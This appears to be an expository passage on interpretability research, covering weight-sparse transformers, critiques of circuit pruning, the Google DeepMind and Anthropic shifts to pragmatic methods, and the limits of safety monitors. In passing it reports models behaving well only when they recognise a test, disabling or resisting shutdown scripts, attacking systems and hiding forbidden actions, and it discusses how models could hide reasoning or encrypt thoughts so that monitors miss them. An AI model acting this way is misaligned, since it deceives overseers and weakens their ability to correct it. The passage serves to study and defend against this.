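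Attention is missing because attention heads have no neurons. Neurons might explain why a model represents "Texas" at one word, but not how a head found that word and moved the information to where the answer appears. Arora and colleagues froze the attention patterns when they estimated the neurons' effects, as Ameisen and colleagues had done in their attribution graphs. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Thinking in Silico*, Goodfire's chief technology officer, Dan Balsam, forecasts that no single tool will cover a whole model. Balsam considers the neuron blocks fairly tractable already, but expects researchers to use parameter decomposition for attention and, for the residual stream, a method that looks for small groups of related directions. To combine the three into one causal model, researchers would also need rules for working out how a change in one kind of unit affects the others.

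## Training a transformer with few connections

OpenAI has tried to avoid having to sort real connections from accidental ones by training transformers that have few connections. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues force most of a network's weights to be exactly zero. A zero weight connects nothing, so a causal model can leave it out without error.

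### Forcing weights to zero

The networks follow the design of GPT-2 but are trained only on Python code. Most have 8 layers and a residual stream 2,048 numbers wide, which gives about 400 million weights. After every training update, the program keeps the weights that are largest in absolute value in each matrix and sets the others to zero. The share it keeps falls steadily over the first half of training. In the sparsest networks, the final share is about one in 1,000, which would leave about 400,000 of 400 million weights.

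Spreading a concept over several neurons takes extra connections, so the limit encourages a network to keep each concept in one neuron. The limit doesn't apply to one part of each network, a table that gives each token a score for every token that might follow it. The table is simple to interpret, and it means the scarce weights don't have to store common pairs of tokens. But with a vocabulary of 2,048 tokens, it has about 4.2 million entries.

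### Cutting a circuit out

Gao and colleagues wrote 20 tasks in which the network has to choose between two ways of continuing a piece of code. To find the circuit for a task, they give every node an on/off switch. A node can be a neuron, one of the numbers in a head's queries, keys or values, or a point where a layer reads from or writes to one number in the residual stream (a channel). Switching a node off fixes it at its average value over ordinary Python code. A search then adjusts the switches to minimise

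$$\text{task loss} + \lambda \times \text{number of nodes left on}.$$

The switches are set the same way for every prompt and every token, so the circuit describes a whole task, unlike an attribution graph, which describes a single prompt. Gao and colleagues look for the smallest circuit with a loss of 0.15, which corresponds to a probability of about 86 per cent for the right answer.

By this measure, circuits in the sparse networks were about 16 times smaller than those in a dense network (one with no forced zeros) that predicted code equally well. In the reverse test, the researchers removed only the circuit and left everything else running, and performance collapsed. The damage should have been much smaller if the networks had backup components, as GPT-2 small does for its name movers.

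The first test is somewhat stricter than the one Wang and colleagues used on the indirect object circuit, because averages over ordinary code help the circuit less than averages over similar sentences do.

### Closing a quotation

One task is to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The network, which is deeper than most of the others, does this with two neurons in its first layer and one attention head in layer 10.

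1. One neuron is positive for both kinds of opening mark, so it detects quotations. The other is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one, so it records the type.
2. The head uses the first neuron's signal as its key, which tells it where to attend, and the second neuron's signal as its value, which is what it copies.
3. At the end of the string, the head's query is a positive constant. The head therefore attends to the opening mark, copies its type and raises the score of the matching closing mark.

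Suppose, with invented numbers, that the opening mark has an attention score of 5 and 20 other tokens each score 0. The mark gets $e^5/(e^5+20)$, or 88 per cent, of the attention. If the type signal is +1 for a double mark, −1 for a single one and 0 elsewhere, the head writes +0.88 or −0.88. With 200 other tokens, the mark's share falls to 43 per cent, but the output's sign still matches the type of mark.

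The complete circuit has 12 nodes and 9 connections. Its two neurons and two attention channels have 41 connections to the rest of the network, so modeling the whole network would also require explaining the other 32. Gao and colleagues are optimistic that someone could have found this circuit by following the connections, without any examples of the task.

They also checked the claim that the query is constant. Fixing it at one value on all kinds of code raised the loss by 0.000026, while setting it to zero raised the loss by 0.000147. The constant therefore accounts for about 82 per cent of what the query contributes, and the remaining 18 per cent depends on something the description leaves out.

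### Counting brackets by averaging

Another task is to close a Python list with one bracket if it is flat and two if it is nested. One attention channel is active at every opening bracket. A head in layer 2 attends about equally to all the tokens so far, so its output effectively measures the share that are opening brackets. A head in layer 4 attends to nothing in the text by default, but if that share is high enough, it attends to the list and writes a signal for two closing brackets.

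The network uses an average to count opening brackets, but the average also depends on the number of tokens, and Gao and colleagues used this to predict mistakes. Two opening brackets among 10 tokens give an average of 0.2, but two among 100 give 0.02, which is lower than the 0.1 for a flat list with one bracket among 10. The network should therefore mistake a long nested list for a flat one, and the full network did. An unmatched bracket in a comment before a flat list made it mistake the flat list for a nested one. This is some of the best evidence in the paper, because the explanation correctly predicted failures on inputs unlike those used to find it. Long lists also caused mistakes in dense networks of similar ability.

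However, the description is short partly because the researchers removed parts that seemed redundant and rescaled others to compensate. The six channels in the description have 283 connections to the rest of the network, and the parts left out have another 1,217. Gao and colleagues think this circuit would be hard to trace without examples of the task.

The researchers chose three tasks that looked simple and interpreted the circuit for each by hand, which took about a day per circuit. They could only partly explain the third circuit, which tracks whether a variable holds a set or a string. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) acknowledges that large parts of the networks' computation remain uninterpreted.

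### The price of readability

Keeping fewer weights in a network of a given size makes its circuits smaller but its predictions worse. Widening the network while keeping the same number of nonzero weights makes the circuits smaller and the predictions better, because the same connections are spread across more neurons. Training for longer improves the predictions but generally makes the circuits larger. Gao and colleagues could not keep the networks readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, and Barez and colleagues describe doing so as a challenge a year later.

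A sparse network also needs 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as a dense one of similar ability, both to train and to run. Much of the problem is hardware, because AI chips get most of their speed from circuits that multiply solid blocks of numbers, and scattered zeros break up the blocks. On Nvidia's H100, those circuits perform about 989 trillion operations a second, compared with about 60 trillion for the rest of the chip. Training also has to calculate updates for the zero weights, since any of them might grow large enough to keep.

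Milder sparsity can save computation. *When Data Is Scarce* (2026) reports that at the best level of sparsity, networks match dense ones with 8 to 10 times fewer training operations. But Gao and colleagues expect that networks with the extreme sparsity that makes circuits readable will probably never match the most capable models.

### Bridges to a dense network

They therefore tried using a sparse network to explain a dense one. They used training to make the two networks' internal states correspond through translators, called bridges, placed before each attention block and each block of neurons. One half of each bridge converts the dense network's activations into the sparse network's, and the other half does the reverse.

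Training penalises errors in translation between the two networks. It also runs mixtures in which one network computes the first few blocks and the other computes the rest, and penalises any difference from the dense network's predictions. Ideally, every mixture of blocks would match those predictions. A 4-layer network has 8 blocks and so 256 possible mixtures, but training covers only those that switch networks once.

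To test the bridges, the researchers chose a channel in the sparse network that records the type of quotation mark. They gave both networks a string with a double mark and changed the dense network's activations by

$$\alpha\,(a_{\text{single}} - a_{\text{double}})\,b,$$

where the two $a$ values are the channel's activations for each type of mark, $b$ is the matching direction in the dense network, and $\alpha$ sets the strength from 0 to 1. The dense network became much more likely to close the string with a single mark. A similar edit, to a channel that records whether a line of code should end in a colon, had a weaker effect.

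These edits show that a readable channel can correspond to something the dense network uses but, as with transcoders, not that the dense network computes it in the same way. Both examples come from 4-layer networks, and Gao and colleagues call the results preliminary. They suggest training bridges only for a narrow but important kind of behaviour, such as deception, which would need less computation than explaining a whole frontier model.

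### Are the circuits really there?

Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their circuits would not fully pass causal scrubbing, which replaces a node's value with its value on a random input, whereas their own test replaces it with its average. If a node is +1 half the time and −1 the other half, its average is 0, so their test doesn't show the effect of either value. In early experiments, the test with random values was much harder to pass. Causal scrubbing also requires values with the same meaning to be interchangeable. When the researchers restricted each node to two values, the circuits still worked on some tasks but not on others.

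*Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful* (Drori, 2026) found more serious problems. Drori trained two-layer networks on simple stories and confirmed that sparse networks usually have smaller circuits. But the same pruning method found a circuit for a nonsense task, in which a sentence about a girl has to continue with "when" and one about a boy with "is". This circuit needed about 30 nodes to be right more than 95 per cent of the time, compared with about 10 for choosing between "she" and "he".

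Pruning also changed the roles of some nodes. One separated questions from statements only in the pruned circuit, not in the full network. In another circuit, a head that normally attends to the name attended equally to every word, and the circuit still worked because the only nodes left to copy from were active on names.

The clearest failure involved sentences such as "when leo went to the shop, mia urged", which should continue with "him". Drori pruned using only pairs of opposite-gender names, for which two rules give the same answers.

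| Sentence | Match the first name | Choose the opposite of the second name |
|---|---|---|
| Leo, then Mia | him | him |
| Rita, then Alex | her | her |
| Leo, then Alex | him | her |

The full network got 81 per cent of the same-gender sentences right, so it could not have been using the second rule. Drori repeated the pruning 100 times with different random starting points, and 77 of the circuits reached the target loss. Many of those followed the second rule and gave the wrong answer on same-gender sentences.

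Drori switched nodes off by setting them to zero, which gave smaller circuits than setting them to their average values. With averages, even choosing between "he" and "she" took about 100 nodes, but Drori thinks the resulting circuits might have been more faithful. The criticism applies to the pruning method, and sparse networks may still be easier to understand. Part of the criticism doesn't apply to Gao and colleagues' predictions about brackets, because they tested those on the full network. One reply to Drori recommends letting an adversary choose which of the supposedly irrelevant nodes to remove, as Bushnaq and colleagues do with pieces of the weights.

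### Beyond the selected circuits

A causal model of the whole network also has to cover the weights outside the published circuits. In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, which argues for pursuing complete understanding, Gao says that randomly chosen neurons and connections are generally much harder to interpret than those in the circuits.

In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) measured how well rules could describe when individual weights matter. They sampled nonzero weights from the neuron blocks of four networks and removed them one at a time. For each weight, a language model used the places where the predictions changed most to write a rule for when the weight matters, such as "the current word is *import* or *from*". To test each rule, they restored the weight only where the rule applied, and then only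 where it didn't.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that removing a weight raises the loss by 0.0004. Restoring it where the rule applies cuts the increase to 0.00004, a recovery of 90 per cent, and restoring it everywhere else recovers only 5 per cent. The rule passes, because it had to recover at least 75 per cent in the first case and at most 25 per cent in the second. A rule also fails if it applies to more than half the text. These are the shares of weights whose rules held up reliably on new text:

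| Network | Weights with a reliable rule |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's sparse network | 15.0% |
| Drori's sparse network | 9.6% |
| Drori's dense network | 1.5% |
| Pythia, 70 million weights | 0.4% |

Sparse training makes a large difference, but 85 per cent of the sampled weights in the best network still have no reliable rule. Some of these weights may need rules about meaning or distant words, which this method can't express. The rules also predict only when a weight matters, and a causal model has to include what the weight does.

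Sparsity also does not guarantee one circuit per task. In *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026) tested OpenAI's sparse networks on differently worded versions of the same task and found that the networks used different circuits for different wordings. These circuits overlapped more in sparser networks, but so did the circuits for unrelated tasks, so the extra overlap may come from reusing the same parts for different tasks rather than from learning one general method.

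Joining the circuits for separate tasks may also not explain how a network combines those tasks. Sheng and Fu (2026), in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, trained networks of about 416 million weights, with up to 90 per cent of them set to zero, to write steps of logical proofs. Some proofs used a single rule, such as proving "p and q", and others combined rules, such as proving "(p and q) or r". The circuits for combined proofs contained parts that were missing from the circuits for the separate rules. Removing those parts from a sparse network made it worse at combined proofs but left its performance on single rules largely intact.

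### Making part of a network sparse

A less demanding option is to restrict only one kind of part. *Sparse Transformer* (Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina, 2026) leaves the weights dense but lets only 8 of the 8,192 neurons in each layer be active at a time. The network has five layers and was trained on children's stories. Given only a description of a neuron, a language model was right 87 per cent of the time about when the neuron would be active, compared with 61 per cent for a dense network with the same loss. For 14 of 15 prompts, 50 or fewer neurons were enough to reproduce at least 95 per cent of the probability of the predicted word, with a median of 12.

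A network like this can also be used to check other methods against known units. Korznikov and colleagues trained a transcoder on one layer, giving it the correct number of features and the correct number active at once. Even in these favourable conditions, it recovered the real neurons only approximately. The neurons' output directions had an average similarity of 0.71 to their closest transcoder features, where 1 is a perfect match. A sparse autoencoder scored 0.47.

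Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, restrict attention in an existing network. They add a gate to every link between two token positions and train the network to open as few gates as possible while keeping its loss below a target. GPT-2 ended up using 0.22 per cent of its attention links, with a target loss of 3.50 and an original loss of 3.48. OLMo-7B, an open model with 7 billion weights, used 0.44 per cent, with a target of 2.29 and an original loss of 2.25.

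On one copying task, 9 heads explained 90 per cent of the sparse GPT-2's preference for the right answer, whereas the original needed 61. Across the other tasks and both models, the sparse circuits had 5 to 97 times fewer attention links. Having fewer links also helps with the attention patterns that Ameisen and colleagues had to freeze. In a graph for "The opposite of 'large' is", five heads carried most of the influence from "large" to "small", compared with more than forty in the original network.

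The method works on much larger models than OpenAI's sparse training does, but it simplifies less of the network. The neuron blocks stay dense, and which gates open depends on the input, so a causal model would still need a rule for when each gate opens. The model would also describe the retrained network, which may not work the same way as the original.

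## Why Google DeepMind and Anthropic moved away from complete explanation

Google DeepMind and Anthropic, two of the companies behind much of this research, no longer treat a complete account of a network as their main goal. Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced its change in December 2025, and Anthropic's announced a similar one a year later. A laboratory could decide this because it thinks a complete account is impossible, expects one to arrive too late, or thinks safety doesn't require one. Only the first reason casts doubt on whether whole-network causal models can exist.

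### Google DeepMind's decision

*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, by Nanda, Engels, Conmy and colleagues, explains why their team at Google DeepMind changed its aim. Nanda, who leads the team, had earlier reverse-engineered the modular addition network, and Conmy had automated the search for circuits. They used to aim for the complete reverse engineering of neural networks. They now work on whatever they think will help artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly the full range of human abilities, turn out well. They concede that, strictly speaking, they are giving up on the older aim.

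Their main example comes from Anthropic. Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed no misaligned behaviour at all on Anthropic's existing tests, but this was because it had become much better at recognising tests and behaved well when it did. Anthropic's researchers recorded the model's activations on a prompt about being tested and on one about talking to a real user, then subtracted the difference from its activations during the tests:

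$$h' = h - \alpha\,(h_{\text{test}} - h_{\text{real}}),$$

where $\alpha$ sets the strength of the change. The rate of misaligned behaviour rose from zero to about 8 per cent. The researchers didn't need to know how the model recognised a test. In a talk the day after the announcement, Nanda, in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, said that the field's pursuit of near-complete understanding had been useless here.

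Google DeepMind acknowledges that the subtracted difference might also contain concepts related to misbehaviour, in which case the edit would have caused the bad behaviour instead of revealing it. The team doubts that this happened, but a causal model would let them check what else the edit changes.

The team argues against the older aim mainly on the grounds that progress has been slow. It cites the familiar obstacles of superposition, errors in trained dictionaries, backup mechanisms that confuse the results of interventions, and the inefficiency of networks trained to be readable. It also notes that a larger sparse autoencoder captures concepts that a smaller one had left in its error terms, so those terms contain real structure as well as noise.

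The team also describes an obstacle that comes from how people now use models. A model working as an agent writes thousands of tokens, chosen partly at random, and reads the results of its actions before it continues. In principle this doesn't require a larger causal model, since the same network runs at every step. But a person would have to follow the causal model through thousands of steps, and a small early error in its predictions could make the rest of the account wrong.

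### Judging methods by tasks

Google DeepMind's researchers spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, and say they learned little in the first six months. They set out to lower the reconstruction error for a given number of active features and succeeded, but nobody could say how low the error had to be, or what an autoencoder with a given error was good for.

The researchers learned more by testing the autoencoders on practical tasks. They had expected a classifier built on a few interpretable features to handle unfamiliar data better than an ordinary classifier, but it mostly did not. Autoencoders also gave poor results when used to remove knowledge from models. They were good for finding features nobody had thought to look for, such as those that indicate whether a model has learned facts about a person, but simpler methods worked better when researchers already knew which concept they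 were looking for.

The team therefore proposes to judge all interpretability research by proxy tasks, which are tests on today's models whose results should indicate progress towards some larger goal. In one example, some researchers train a hidden goal into a model and others try to find it. A proxy task can also be a prediction, such as which small change to a prompt will stop a model from deceiving its user.

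Google DeepMind wants to apply the same standard to attempts at complete explanation. This is reasonable for a tool with a defined job, but less so for a half-finished causal model, which might have little practical use until it covers most of a network. The autoencoder results are also evidence about one method, and are weaker evidence about splitting up weights or reading neurons directly, which don't depend on a dictionary of activations.

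### Anthropic's decision

Anthropic had described the ambitious aim vividly. In a 2021 passage that testingthewaters quotes, its researchers compared their work to turning a compiled program back into readable source code. Amodei, the company's chief executive, later hoped for something like a precise MRI scan that would "fully reveal the inner workings of an AI model", and thought recent breakthroughs had put the field on the right track.

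On 3 December 2026, Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, wrote that the team had shifted towards research likely to help safety work at once or within 6 to 18 months. It also continues to study how models think at other levels of description. Part of the explanation is that a complete account of a model's mechanisms has proven difficult. But several of the reasons concern problems that Anthropic already has:

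- **Hidden reasoning.** Companies check models partly by reading the reasoning they write before answering. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing its reasoning down, and OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is less useful for monitoring than GPT-5.6 Sol's.
- **Investigations.** AI systems, including Claude, have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions. Someone has to find out why, and explain it to the public.
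- **Training.** Anthropic wants to predict how its training will affect a model's alignment.

The first reason is also relevant to Google DeepMind's advice from a year earlier to start with simple methods such as reading a model's written reasoning. Those methods become less useful as models do more of their thinking without writing it down.

Lindsey reports more success with tools that translate internal activity into text. The best documented is the natural language autoencoder, which Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, built from two copies of the model under study. One copy, the verbalizer $V$, turns an activation $h$ into a written description. The other, the reconstructor $R$, sees only the description and tries to recover the activation:

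$$\hat{h} = R(V(h)).$$

Training rewards the pair for making $\hat{h}$ close to $h$. The compressed form is ordinary prose, so it doesn't need a specialist to interpret it, as a sparse autoencoder's list of features does. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* reports that the descriptions, like the earlier attribution graphs, show Claude planning rhymes in advance.

In the pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the descriptions revealed cases where the model had recognised a test without saying so. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked such findings with other methods. According to Lindsey, translation tools are now the basis of monitors that Anthropic runs in production, though they are not yet reliable enough to be a primary defence.

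### Impossible, too late or unnecessary

The two laboratories made similar decisions for somewhat different reasons.

| Judgement about complete explanation | Google DeepMind | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Impossible | Not claimed. The team says it can't rule out success with more time and investment | Described as difficult |
| Too late | Claimed. The team wants results within about ten years and gives extra weight to AGI arriving in two to five | The main reason. Anthropic needs help with monitoring and investigations now |
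| Unnecessary for safety | Claimed outright | Implied at most, by the use of partial methods |

Nanda has been more pessimistic in person than in the joint announcement. Wiblin, who interviewed him, reports that Nanda thinks the most ambitious version of the project is probably dead. *Interview Neel Nanda on the race to read AI minds* quotes him as seeing no realistic world in which people understand models well enough to give robust guarantees. His prediction concerns guarantees, which demand more than a readable causal model does.

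The judgement about timing depends on forecasts of AGI as well as on interpretability. Someone who expected AGI in 40 years could accept all of Google DeepMind's evidence and still choose the slower project. The team replies that frequent tests against reality would speed up research even if AGI is a long way off. Its members disagree about how much open-ended science to do, and they want some of the field to continue with it.

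Much of the field was still trying to reverse-engineer neural networks when Google DeepMind changed course. Shallow Review's *Reverse engineering* estimated that the equivalent of 100 to 200 full-time researchers were working on this. Shallow Review (2025) estimated 30 to 60 for pragmatic interpretability.

### Gao's case for the ambitious aim

Four days after Google DeepMind's announcement, Leo Gao, who led OpenAI's work on sparse transformers, published a reply of sorts, *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*. Gao compares partial methods to debugging a program by making it print messages. Each message gives a little information, but together they may mislead the programmer. A debugger shows the program's whole state, and often reveals at once that the programmer had assumed something false. Seeing the whole state matters most when two explanations predict the same outward behaviour,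 as they would if a model were scheming but hiding it well.

Gao also argues that future models will probably differ a lot from today's. If we don't know why a safety method works, we can't tell which changes will break it. Gao expects many pragmatic methods to break at some point.

Google DeepMind studied why Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that was about to shut it down in the middle of a set of maths problems. The model's written reasoning suggested that it was confused about which instruction took priority. When the researchers stated in the prompt that the shutdown came first, it always complied. They had found the cause and a fix without looking inside the model. But Palisade, another research group, later found that some of OpenAI's Codex models occasionally resisted shutdown even with the clearer prompt. Google DeepMind could only speculate about the reason, because those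 models are closed. A complete causal model of Gemini wouldn't have explained Codex, but it might have shown what Gemini's compliance depended on, and so what to check in the next model.

Gao also disputes that ambitious work lacks good feedback. Researchers could replace a model's activations with values estimated from written explanations and check whether the model still performs well, or they could use causal scrubbing. According to Gao, every existing technique scores exactly zero on the strongest tests anyone has devised, so researchers use weaker tests and can measure progress by moving to harder ones. The zero scores also show how far existing techniques were from the goal.

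As a next step, Gao proposes an interpretable GPT-1. The original was OpenAI's 2018 language model, with about 117 million weights. Gao presumably means a new network of similar ability, since the sparse method trains networks from scratch. This is a sensible target because the network would have to handle general text rather than 20 coding tasks, but would be small enough for a large laboratory to supply the extra computation that sparse training needs. Gao hopes that researchers would find recurring patterns in it that make an interpretable GPT-2 easier to build. But the readable circuits found so far cover only a small part of each sparse network, so even an interpretable GPT-1 requires much more than scaling up the current method.

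One commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* raises a broader objection to Google DeepMind's approach. The commenter doubts that Newton or Darwin could have said in advance how their theories would be useful, and thinks that demanding such a plan steers people away from important discoveries. Another replies that the vast majority of the world's progress comes from small improvements. Both may be right, but neither point settles whether there is a theory of neural networks to be found.

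### Do complex systems have short explanations?

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, and Laura Hiscott made a more basic criticism from outside the field. They argued in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025) that complex systems are hard to compress into short mechanisms. If Hendrycks and Hiscott are right, better tools won't help, because no short and accurate account exists.

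Part of this is certainly true. Suppose a model has memorised a million random seven-digit telephone numbers. Each number takes about 23 bits to write down, so any account that predicts all the answers needs at least 23 million bits, or nearly three megabytes. But the mechanism could still just find the name and output the number next to it. A causal model could state that rule in one line and keep the numbers in an appendix. The table of token scores in OpenAI's sparse networks is similar.

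The harder case is a mass of small rules that are neither random facts nor instances of one general rule. Google DeepMind's researchers suspect that networks contain many of these. They think a network has some legible structure that accounts for the main features of its behaviour, and a long tail of messier heuristics that also matter for performance. They think interpretability has succeeded with the legible structure but made little progress on the heuristics. A network that does modular addition has a short explanation because the task itself has one, but there is much less reason to expect a short explanation for a network that models ordinary language.

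A commenter on Gao's essay considers two goals weaker than complete explanation and sees problems with both. The commenter starts from the premise that a person can't hold a full account of an AI system in mind, because the system has absorbed so much detail about the world. The first weaker goal is for the person to be able to answer any particular question, given enough time. To be sure of the answer, though, they would have to show that nothing elsewhere in the network overrides it, which would mean dealing with all that detail again. The second is to settle for good but imperfect arguments. The commenter used to be more hopeful about this, but thinks backup mechanisms make it hard in practice, and asks how the ambitious project would then differ from the pragmatic one.

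An imperfect causal model would still be meant to cover the whole network and include an estimate of how large its gaps are, while steering vectors and monitors are not meant to do either. Engineers often rely on incomplete models of complicated machines, provided they know how large the errors can be. Nobody has yet found a useful limit on the errors for neural networks.

Another commenter, a mathematician, wonders whether each small region of the data might have a good explanation even though no single explanation covers them all. This would weaken the criticism, since each explanation could be short. But someone would still need to know which explanation applies to a new input, and millions of explanations would be no easier to read than the network.

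### Handing the work to AI agents

Some supporters of the ambitious aim accept that people can't do all the work and expect AI to do it. One commenter on Gao's essay thinks a research programme should count as promising if it could produce results in ten years with a lot of AI labour. Cammarata is optimistic about neurons partly because of methods that use AI labour, and also wants to run experiments "at agentic scale".

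Agents can already do some of the work. They wrote the neuron descriptions that Goodfire tested, and they have investigated models that researchers deliberately misaligned. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that agents with natural language autoencoders did better than agents with other tools on an automated version of that task, and could succeed without access to the data that had misaligned the model.

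Agents would help more with describing single neurons than with checking pairs of them. If an agent took ten minutes to describe a neuron, a thousand agents working in parallel could describe all 1.3 million in the largest Gemma 3 model in nine days. Checking the model's 800 billion pairs of neurons would take them about 25 years, even at one second per pair, so they would have to find a way to skip nearly all the pairs without missing the important ones. More agents wouldn't remove the worst-case difficulty of circuit search either, because the theorems apply to machines as well as people.

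Automation also doesn't make the result shorter or easier to read. A person could instead ask questions of an AI that had studied the network, and check its answers by intervening on the network. This could be very useful, but the AI would be the one that understood the network. Trusting its answers would also be risky if it had the same faults as the model being studied. Gao's tests would help, because to pass them an explanation has to predict what the network does, regardless of who wrote it.

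### What a monitor can establish

A monitor can provide good evidence that something is present in a model without a full causal account of it. For example, a natural language autoencoder's output might indicate that the model has recognised a test, and an independent method might support that finding. The evidence is stronger if suppressing the recognition changes the model's behaviour. This may be enough for many practical decisions, such as whether to delay a release.

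The text still needs checking, because the training described above doesn't directly reward true descriptions. Suppose the verbalizer wrote "gardening" whenever an activation meant "this is a test", and the reconstructor learned to translate it back. The reconstruction would be perfect, but the text would mislead human readers. Such a code is less likely because both parts start as copies of a language model, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the descriptions became more informative as training went on. But *The pragmatic interpretability trap* objects that the verbalizer can invent the thoughts that people want to monitor, and that nobody can trace a statement back to the part of the activation that produced it. Even a true description of what an activation contains doesn't explain what the network does with it.

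It is much harder to use a monitor to show that something is absent. If researchers plant 300 examples of deception, a monitor that misses 1 per cent of such cases still has about a 5 per cent chance of catching them all. This calculation also assumes that real deception resembles the planted kind. Google DeepMind gives the example of a lie detector that responds only to explicit thoughts such as "I should lie now". Such a detector could score perfectly on a benchmark but miss a model that deceives more subtly.

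Using a monitor can also make it less reliable. Training a model until the monitor stops flagging it may remove the bad behaviour, or it may teach the model to represent that behaviour in a form the monitor can't detect. Choosing between finished models by their monitor scores can have the same effects, but more slowly. One of Gao's commenters thinks deeper understanding would be more robust, because developers could find and correct the cause of a problem instead of training against the monitor. Another suggests that a model might in effect encrypt its thoughts, leaving nothing for a monitor to recognise. The computation would still be somewhere in the weights, but a causal model would expose it only if it covered that part of the network.
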